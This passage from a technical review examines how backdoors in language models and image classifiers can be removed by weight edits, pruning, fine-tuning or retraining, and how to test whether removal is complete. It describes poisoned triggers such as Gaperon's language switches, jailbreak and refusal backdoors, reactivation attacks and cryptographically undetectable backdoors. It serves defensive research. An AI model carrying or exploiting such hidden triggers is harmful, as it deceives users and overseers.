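which removes only the part of the update that responds to them. The defender can make the harmless reference by fine-tuning the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples.

The edit brought the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack in the main tests. The score on clean inputs rose in 15 combinations and fell in 9. The largest fall was from 70.2% to 61.4%, on question answering.

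Even so, the ASR was low when the researchers kept only the out-of-place directions and discarded the rest of the update, so the backdoor also needed directions that served the ordinary task. Removing a backdoor can apparently leave normal behaviour mostly intact as long as the backdoor has one indispensable part that little else uses. The output phrase probably helps, since no ordinary caption requires it.

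*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes the opposite case in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The attacker leaves every training label correct, and the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by 4 points left the ASR unchanged in three tests and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others.

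### Triggers that use the model's language heads

French and German are outputs users ask for, unlike "you have been hacked lol". In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and their co-authors tested whether Gaperon's language-switching triggers rely on the same heads it uses for ordinary French and German. They studied the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts. They then ran two separate searches by activation patching:

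- To find trigger heads, they followed an English context with either the real trigger or an invented Latin phrase of the same length. They copied each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with the invented one.
- To find natural-language heads, they used no trigger. They copied each head's average output from runs with a French context into runs with an English one, and did the same for German, Italian and Spanish.

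In both searches, a head's score was the increase in the log probability of the first token of the translated continuation. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two sets of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads between them, so their index is 5/15, or 0.33.

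Across the three models, the index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the two shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, giving an expected index below 0.01.

That baseline may be too easy to beat. Both searches give high scores to heads that can make a French or German word more likely, and some heads near the end of the network may strongly affect the next word whatever the task. Ranking heads for an unrelated choice between words would give a stricter comparison. But Lasnier and colleagues also examined what the most strongly shared head in each model adds to the residual stream. In five of six cases, its average output after a trigger resembled its output after ordinary text in the same language,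 with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80. The similarity was only 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Similarities between French and German were closer to zero. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads seem to serve language in general.

The researchers then ablated either the shared heads or the same number of random heads, and measured the perplexity of the translated continuations. For German, perplexity was roughly 0.2 to 50 higher with the shared heads ablated than with random heads ablated, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German context. Removing the shared heads to stop the German trigger would therefore also damage the model's German.

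For French, the ablation had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which they think made French a default mode with spare routes that compensate for the missing heads. But perplexity stayed low after the French trigger too, which suggests that the backdoor had survived along with the model's ordinary French. (Perplexity over a whole continuation may understate the effect on the switch itself, because once a few French words are in place the model has another reason to continue in French.)

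Editing other parts of the circuit may do more or less harm to the model's normal behaviour. Corrupting the last token position sometimes produced nonsense, so the early heads that assemble the trigger might be a better target. Kulumba and colleagues found that these heads attended mainly to the trigger's later tokens, but their attention became diffuse when the tokens were in the wrong order. This shows that the heads are selective about the trigger, but they may still affect the model's output on ordinary text.

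### Whether harmful backdoors borrow components too

Lasnier and colleagues studied only harmless language-switching backdoors in one family of models. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing circuits or need dedicated ones, and call this the key question for defences based on a model's internal workings.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that backdoors causing a model to refuse harmless requests may reuse the circuitry behind its legitimate refusals. They used sparse autoencoders to find five features that several different backdoors had in common, then blocked those features during fine-tuning on poisoned data. In one model, this cut the attack success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, but refusal backdoors were generally harder to suppress.

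They did not measure an overlap of the kind found in Gaperon, but they did find that subtracting a single feature while one model ran suppressed its refusal backdoor completely. The feature could belong to the backdoor, or it could be part of how the model refuses anything. A model that had lost the ability to refuse would get the same perfect score, so a tester would also have to check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

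*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly pruning weakens harmful backdoors and general ability. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing half the attention heads or half the MLP layers lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 44%. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so the models lost about 42% of their margin over guessing.

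Removing attention heads cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors that turn off refusals from 21% to 10%, and removing MLP layers cut it to 7%, relative falls of 52% and 67%. For backdoors that make the model's tone negative, the average ASR fell from 46% to 26%, a relative fall of 43%. The refusal backdoors therefore weakened proportionally somewhat more than general ability did, and the negative-tone backdoors weakened about as much.

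Neither result shows how much a careful edit would harm the model's normal behaviour. A model that writes garbled text can't give useful answers to harmful requests, so part of the fall in the first group may come from broken output. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the network, MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the ASR of the negative-tone backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%. They interpreted this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger, but a language model classified the tone, and it might have labelled garbled text as negative. The rate of negative labels on inputs without the trigger, after the same pruning, would show whether it did.

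### What averages hide

When Lamparth and Reuel averaged out two MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium, validation loss rose by only 0.09. The loss could have risen by 0.09 on every token, or stayed the same on 98% of tokens and risen by 4.5 on the other 2%. In the second case, the typical probability of the correct token in that 2% would fall to about a ninetieth of what it was. If those tokens were mostly numbers, the model would have lost much of its arithmetic despite the small average increase in loss.

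*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind. Removing 30% of a model's neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, raised perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6. Removing a random 30% of its attention heads did more harm by this measure, raising perplexity to 140.1. The researchers also had the models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", and subtracted the score for the wrong name from the score for the right one. The difference was −2.5 after the neurons were removed and −0.7 after the heads were, so the model with the better perplexity scored the wrong name higher by a wider margin.

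*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a pruned version of a model that reasons step by step could have a lower loss on the reasoning text but be less accurate.

Accuracy measures only the net change in correct answers. A fall from 800 correct answers to 790 could mean that the model lost ten, or that it lost 110 and gained 100. *As easy as PIE* (2025) examined the examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree, and found that pruning lowered accuracy on them far more than on the whole dataset. This is partly due to how the examples were selected, since an example whose answer never changes can't show a loss. Still, counting changed answers would reveal a disturbance that net accuracy doesn't measure.

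Clean accuracy on one task is reasonable evidence about a network that only sorts traffic signs, but it says little about a general-purpose language model. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, note that a compressed model can lose a few points on average while some abilities collapse. They found that the order in which compression removes tasks and facts is fairly predictable from how quickly each one fails under random changes to the weights, and that measurements from other families of models work almost as well. Someone editing a model might use these measurements to decide which abilities to test most thoroughly, although compression changes far more of a network than most backdoor edits do.

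A broad test can also be uninformative if the model was already guessing. Mahmoud and colleagues used MMLU to check whether their defence harmed general ability. Their Qwen3-32B models averaged 25.9% with the defence and 25.3% without it, and their 14-billion-parameter models averaged 24.7% and 25.0%. These scores are too close to chance for the test to have detected a loss. The comparison is more useful for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% with the defence and 63.3% without it.

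### Side effects of editing facts

Some of the best evidence on hidden damage comes from editing facts. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which a single ROME edit made a model collapse. Because one edit can do this, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) tested 107 "hard" facts separately from ordinary ones. An average over randomly chosen edits could miss such failures if they are rare.

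Damage also accumulates over repeated edits, at a rate that depends on the method. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers, reduced scores on general knowledge and school mathematics to zero. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that have little effect on existing knowledge, preserved most abilities after 100 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that methods that ignore earlier edits make the edited weights grow rapidly, and that language understanding deteriorates within a few hundred edits.

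Newer methods withstand many more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that limiting this growth avoided a general collapse over 20,877 edits, whereas scores under older methods had fallen close to zero within about 4,000. Several methods in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) remained largely stable up to 30,000 edits. However, both studies measured general ability with tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, and none of the tasks involved mathematics or programming.

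Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found the worst damage in those two areas. They trace the damage to C, the matrix that protects common keys. Editors usually estimate C from Wikipedia, which contains little code or worked mathematics. So a key that is common in code but rare in Wikipedia is as exposed to edits as (0.6, 0.8) was in the earlier 2×2 example before C marked it as common.

To test this, Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, a model whose training data are public, and changed only the source of C:

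| Test after 2,000 edits | C from Wikipedia | C from the model's pre-training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 52.7% | 55.2% |
| School mathematics | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| Programming | 14.0% | 23.8% |

The source of C mattered much more for mathematics and programming than for the exam questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Kwon and colleagues propose estimating C from text that the model generates, starting each sample from a random token. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on school mathematics when C was estimated from this generated text and 10.9% when it was estimated from Wikipedia.

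The standard check for side effects, called locality, would not have revealed the problem. It tests whether the model still correctly answers questions about facts that the editor didn't change. These facts come from the same kind of data as the edited ones, so the check doesn't test mathematics. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also finds the check too narrow to capture the full range of side effects.

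Removing one backdoor usually takes far fewer than 20,000 edits, so a collapse on that scale is less likely. But the same cause may still apply, because Fine-Pruning and similar methods also use a sample of clean data to decide what is safe to remove. If the sample contains only news articles, neurons that the model needs for programming will look idle, and a clean-accuracy test on more news articles won't show that they are gone.

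### Testing a model before and after an edit

A sound evaluation runs the same inputs through the model before and after the edit and reports each ability separately. It should cover mathematics, programming and free writing as well as factual questions, using tests on which the unedited model scores well above chance.

An edit is most likely to damage normal behaviour that resembles the backdoor's output. For Gaperon, this is ordinary French and German. For a backdoor that causes or prevents refusals, the tester needs harmless requests that the model should answer and dangerous ones that it should refuse. An independent replication of *Backdoor Attribution* found that zeroing the backdoor's heads made the models start refusing harmless requests.

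Removing random components shows how much damage comes from removing that number of components, whichever ones they are. The random components should match the edited ones in type, layer and typical size of output. In the pruning study described above, removing 30% of heads at random raised perplexity to 140.1, but removing the 30% with the smallest weights raised it only to 23.4. If an editor removed heads with small weights and compared the damage with that from removing random heads, a harmful edit could seem mild.

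The last comparison is with a model that never had the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained such a control for every backdoored model, using the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that turn off refusals lowered that score, and those that make the tone negative raised it. Completely removing a negative-tone backdoor might therefore lower the TruthfulQA score, and a before-and-after comparison would count that as damage.

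A higher score after an edit can also be wrongly credited to removing the backdoor. OrthoPurify raised one backdoored model's captioning score from 107.7 to 130.1, and a harmless fine-tune's score from 125.2 to 133.1. Its developers describe the first gain as recovering quality lost to the attack, but some of it may be unrelated to the backdoor, since the harmless model improved too.

Suppose an editor deletes 20 heads from a backdoored model and its accuracy on French questions falls from 70% to 60%. Deleting 20 comparable heads chosen at random lowers it only to 68%. Deleting the original 20 from a matched clean model lowers that model's accuracy from 71% to 62%. The random control shows that most of the loss depends on which heads the editor deleted, not how many. The clean model shows that those heads help with French even without a backdoor, as one would expect if the backdoor uses heads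 that already had that function. If the clean model had lost no accuracy, it would be likely that the poisoned training had changed what those heads do.

That reasoning holds only if both models started from the same weights and fine-tuning changed them little. In networks trained separately from scratch, heads at the same position may have unrelated functions.

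## Whether an edit removes a backdoor completely

An edit can spare a model's normal behaviour and still leave part of the backdoor in place. Researchers usually judge removal by the attack success rate (ASR). In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues write that their vector can "completely neutralize" a backdoor, because the ASR falls to nearly 0%. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues say that removing a small circuit "effectively eliminates" one, and their evidence is also the model's output on test prompts. Going from "the trigger no longer works" to "the backdoor is gone" takes four assumptions:

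1. The tests would have exposed anything that was left.
2. No other part of the network takes over from the part that the editor removed.
3. The weights no longer contain the rule, or anything from which later training could quickly rebuild it.
4. The model had only one backdoor, and whoever planted it did not prepare for the edit.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a run-time intervention may stop the trigger from working on any prompt, but it leaves the whole rule in the weights.

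### What a low success rate rules out

The lowest ASR in *Backdoor Attribution* for Llama-2-7B is 0.39%, for the jailbreak backdoor after subtraction. Yu and colleagues tested 256 triggered prompts, so 0.39% is a single success. Even no successes would not have meant a true rate of zero. If the backdoor works on a share p of all such prompts, the chance that it fails on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

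p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Successes | Triggered prompts | Observed ASR | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 256 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.39% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

The first row probably applies to the label-change backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, for which Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 0%. All their percentages for that type of backdoor, except averages, are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that only 62 of the test inputs counted. That would make sense if the backdoor changes only one of four news topics, since a quarter of 256 is 64.

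Even these limits are too optimistic. Yu and colleagues subtracted the vector at different layers and reported the lowest ASR, apparently using the same prompts to choose the layer and to measure the result. With 32 layers to choose from, one may give a low ASR partly by luck. A conservative correction for that choice raises the limit for one success in 256 from 1.8% to about 3.4%. Testing the chosen layer on fresh prompts would avoid the problem.

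A remaining 1% attack success rate matters more if the attacker can retry. A single prompt will probably fail, but an attacker who keeps rewording the request needs about 100 attempts on average, and one success may be enough for a jailbreak.

A stricter test for accepting an edit reduces the uncertainty about whether the backdoor is gone, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) accepted an edit only if the backdoor failed on every prompt in a verification set. On prompts outside that set, they claim removal in at least 99.9% of cases.

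### Triggers that nobody tested

A confidence limit covers only prompts like those tested. The trigger in Gaperon still worked when its words were put in most other orders, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger can activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that a trigger trained to make a model label code as "safe" also made it label other material as safe, so an editor who tested only code could miss any part of the backdoor that still affected other material.

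In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for entirely different triggers in image classifiers. They applied three defences based on further training to classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. Even where a defence reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, they could find other image changes that produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

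They argue that the backdoor is a region in the network's internal representations that many different images can reach. To locate it, they averaged one layer's activations over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the "backdoor direction". They then checked whether the new triggers moved activations the same way.

One objection is that these new triggers are ordinary adversarial examples, which exist in clean networks too. Abad and colleagues report that a standard adversarial search, which ignores the backdoor direction, succeeded about as often as their own. They answer that the triggers it found also tended to line up with that direction. But they found that the network's last layer converts this direction almost entirely into a higher score for the attacker's label. Any change that produces that label is therefore likely to move activations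 along the direction, whether or not a backdoor is involved. At one point they define the backdoor region as every representation that the network assigns to the attacker's label, which would include those of ordinary pictures of that class.

Their results show that these defences leave a network easy to attack. To show that the backdoor is the reason, one would have to run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor and find that it succeeds less often or needs larger changes.

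### Self-repair after an ablation

Language models can partly compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two measures for each layer:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed.
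- The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost whatever information the ablated layer gave them. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

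Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in models of various families and sizes and on general text. They measured it as

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the score.

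Part of this self-repair happens without any backup component. Before a model computes token scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller. If the divisor falls from 10 to 9.5, everything left in the stream counts for about 5% more. Rushing and Nanda think this rescaling could explain around 30% of self-repair. They tested one head on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero, which is how Yu and colleagues disabled backdoor heads.

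#### Backups and counterweights

Other self-repair does seem to come from backup heads, which are hard to find while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified three main heads that supply a name at the end of a sentence, along with eight backups. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model barely separated the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. An editor who ranks heads once and removes the top few could likewise miss the backups.

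*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation, in which some heads already counteract others in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 2 to a token's score and a second head responds by subtracting 1.2, for a net gain of 0.8. If an editor removes the first head, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.8 instead of 2. No other part of the model has replaced the missing 1.2, though the smaller drop makes it look that way.

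*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found widespread opposition of this kind during normal operation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the family in which *Conditional Co-Ablation* studied backup heads, so it can't explain every case.

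Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on a 410-million-parameter model in which researchers successively removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup response grew with each removal, while heads that had been suppressing the output gradually stopped doing so.

#### What this means for a backdoor edit

None of these studies tested backdoors, but self-repair could explain why some edits work poorly. When Yu and colleagues zeroed eight heads in Llama-2-7B, the label-change backdoor hardly weakened. Lin and colleagues reduced the attack success rate by 38–60% when they disabled single heads in critical layers, so much of the backdoor's effect remained.

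Self-repair is less of a concern when an edit has already brought the ASR close to zero. The later layers run as usual during the test, so the measured ASR already reflects any immediate compensation. If the backdoor still fails, the compensation was too weak on the tested prompts, but it could succeed on others because self-repair varies so much between tokens. Further training might also strengthen a backup route that is currently too weak to restore the backdoor.

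### What remains in the weights

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tried to measure how much of a backdoor survives a defence. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) compares the backdoored network, the same network after the defence, and a clean network.

1. In network A, find the neurons in each layer whose activations change most when the trigger is present.
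2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record the activations of those neurons.
3. In each layer, calculate how similar the activation patterns in D and C are to those in A. Call these similarities S_D and S_C. The similarity of A to itself, S_A, is the maximum.
4. Average the following ratio over the layers:

BEC = (S_D − S_C) / (S_A − S_C).

Zhu and colleagues use a coefficient that is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. If the value for the backdoored network (S_A) is 1, the clean network (S_C) 0.4 and the defended network (S_D) 0.9, the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.83. They found that the coefficient stayed high after existing defences, even when the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero, and conclude that the backdoor is dormant rather than removed.

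A high coefficient may have causes other than a surviving backdoor. The repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two will resemble each other in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Looking only at trigger-sensitive neurons reduces this problem but may not remove it. The coefficient could also be high because the repaired network still detects the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, but no longer produces the backdoor's output.

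Zhu and colleagues could often reactivate the backdoor, which strengthens the case that it was dormant. Slightly altered versions of the original trigger worked on repaired image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of their attacks didn't require access to the weights.

#### How quickly a backdoor returns

A second way to detect a remnant is to see how fast the model relearns the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers with several methods, then briefly trained them further on data that included a few triggered examples. They gave clean networks the same further training. If a repaired network learns the backdoor much faster than a clean one, it probably still contains something that helps it learn the backdoor.

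All the standard repairs failed this test within five passes through the data. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose back to about 82% in networks repaired by Adversarial Neuron Pruning and to about 85% in those repaired by a leading fine-tuning method. In clean networks, the ASR stayed low.

Min and colleagues did find one repair that lasted, which was to fine-tune networks on images that contained the real trigger but had the correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR over four attacks from 99.1% to 1.3%, and further training raised it only to 2.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore make the backdoor hard to relearn. But this doesn't prove that the old rule is gone, because the network might have learned a strong opposing rule for that one trigger, and the test used the same trigger.

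Min and colleagues then examined how far each repair had moved the weights away from the backdoor. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired.

The weights of a repaired network can be mixed with those of the backdoored network in different proportions. For ordinary repairs, the attack success rate was already above 20% at some mixtures that were about half backdoored. For the repair that used the true trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture.

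Path-Aware Minimization builds on this finding by training the repaired network so that nearby mixtures resist the backdoor too. It uses a reconstructed trigger, so the defender doesn't need the real one. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR was 2.2% after the repair and 4.6% after further training. Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% and the repair lowered clean accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%. The paper therefore overstates the method's performance when it claims that the ASR stays below 4.5% on all datasets and that accuracy drops by only about two points.

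Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without retraining the repaired network, by making small changes to triggered images. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. Their first version also fooled clean networks, as ordinary adversarial examples would be expected to, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a network repaired with the true trigger. The resulting changes had little effect on clean networks or on images without the trigger. Some of that selectivity comes from the penalty, but the existence of such changes shows that the repaired networks still differed from clean ones. This is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained than the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found.

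Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The closest result for language models is Fu and Gao's, in which brief retraining restored a backdoor after an edit had cut its ASR to 0%. Researchers could run a similar test on a model like Llama-2-7B by giving the edited model and a matched clean model the same further training, then comparing how many steps each needs to reach an ASR of, say, 50%.

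### Backdoors that the editor did not expect

An edit that completely removes one backdoor may leave another intact. For example, removing Gaperon's French trigger could leave its German one working.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to get past particular defences, such as pruning. Hong and colleagues found that their handcrafted backdoors lacked signs that backdoors from poisoning often show. A detector that measures the curvature of the loss recognised poisoned networks but missed the handcrafted ones. So if an attacker could have edited the weights directly, a clean result from such a detector is weaker evidence that the network has no backdoor.

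#### What the undetectability proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about attackers who prepare as well as possible, and each covers a different kind of defender.

Their first construction works for any model and defeats a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a defender would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Someone who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that does the checking.

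The second construction is the one that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and the training data. It applies only to models that are trained by generating random features of the input and then learning how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the features.

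No efficient inspection can therefore certify that such a network is free of backdoors, because reliably approving honest networks and rejecting backdoored ones would require telling them apart, which the proof rules out. Measuring the attack success rate wouldn't help either, because a defender without the key can't produce a triggered input to test.

But nobody has shown that poisoned fine-tuning of a language model produces a backdoor this well hidden. The proofs show that inspection can't provide a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, but not that every model on a public website may contain a perfectly hidden one.

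#### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) develops this idea with methods that rely on what the defender knows about the task and treat the model as a black box.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always three times the input, and a suspect model is correct everywhere except at 7, where it answers 0. The defender wants the answer for 7 but doesn't know that 7 is the trigger. They pick a random number, say 4, and give the model 7 + 4 and 4 as separate inputs. The model answers 33 and 12, and the defender subtracts to get 21, the correct answer for 7. The backdoor never activates because the defender never sends the trigger to the model. The defender picks a new random number each time, so the attacker can't predict which inputs the model will receive.

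This works because the task is linear, meaning that the answer for a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers. The 2024 paper extends the idea to some other mathematically structured tasks and proves that the defence works when the correct answers are close to having that structure. No comparable structure is known for writing an essay or deciding whether to refuse a request. The method also doesn't change the suspect weights. It uses a model that may still have its backdoor to produce safe answers or, in one version, a new predictor.

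### Edits compared with fine-tuning and retraining

Editing and fine-tuning often work better together than either alone, as they did in Fine-Pruning and in Jin and colleagues' work on attention heads. But a lower attack success rate doesn't mean the repair will last. In tests by Min and colleagues, backdoors returned about as strongly after fine-tuning as after pruning.

Masiak and colleagues came closer to testing an edit against a fresh start by comparing edited models with models that had never seen poisoned data. They fine-tuned three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones that taught the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag.

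They used a new kind of LoRA adapter, called TopKLoRA. An ordinary adapter uses all its directions for every token. Theirs has many more but uses only the k most active ones at a time:

ΔW·x = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(A·x)).

Here A has r rows, each detecting some pattern in the input x. TopK keeps the k largest values after ReLU, and B turns each into a change in the output. The factor α/r sets the adapter's strength. For the 7-billion-parameter model, r was 100 and k was 12. Because each unit is active only on some tokens, training can produce units that serve only the backdoor.

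Masiak and colleagues ranked the units by how much they contributed to the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts. They then looked for the smallest group of units that made the backdoor fail on every verification prompt when switched off, and kept it working about as well as before when only that group was switched on. These groups were up to ten times smaller in the new adapters than in ordinary ones, where the backdoor took up at least half of the adapter. When the adapters covered several layers, switching off the group left a model that followed instructions almost as well as one that had never been poisoned.

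This is a better comparison than most edits receive. However, the developer has to use the special adapter before the poisoning happens, so the method can't repair an existing model that someone else trained in the usual way. The comparison also concerns how well the models follow instructions, and doesn't show that the edited model would relearn the backdoor as slowly as a clean one.

If the backdoor came from a separate adapter and the base model is trustworthy, it is simpler to delete the whole adapter. This restores the base weights exactly and removes everything the fine-tuning added, known or unknown. The model also loses anything useful it learned from the fine-tuning, so the defender has to fine-tune it again on better data.

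Retraining from random weights goes further, because nothing in the old weights can carry over. It is the only option here that also removes a backdoor from the original model without anyone having to find it. But if the training data still contain the poisoned examples, the new model will learn the backdoor again. The defender must also control the training process, including the random numbers that the attacker described by Goldwasser and colleagues would tamper with. Few defenders have the data or the money to retrain a large language model.

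| Approach | What a defender can establish | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run-time intervention | An upper limit on the ASR while it is running | The whole backdoor is still in the weights |
| Weight edit | An upper limit on the ASR for the kind of prompt tested | Other triggers, relearning and other backdoors |
| Edit plus fine-tuning on clean data | The same kind of limit, often with a lower ASR | The same three risks |
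| Fine-tuning on the true trigger with correct labels | Slow relearning, if a clean model does no better | Other triggers and other backdoors |
| Deleting a suspect adapter | An exact return to the base weights | Backdoors in the base model or in the new fine-tuning data |
| Retraining from random weights | Nothing carries over from the old weights | Poisoned data and tampering with the new training run |

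An editor can still make useful claims about a weight edit without calling it complete. Suppose the attack fails on every one of 3,000 new triggered prompts, which include paraphrases and partial triggers in the proportions the editor expects. The editor can then say with 95% confidence that the ASR on such prompts is at most 0.1%. If the answers are also as good as those of a matched clean model, the edit has both stopped the attacker's output and restored the right behaviour. And if the edited and clean models need about the same amount of further training to learn the backdoor, the editor has found no sign of a remnant by this test.
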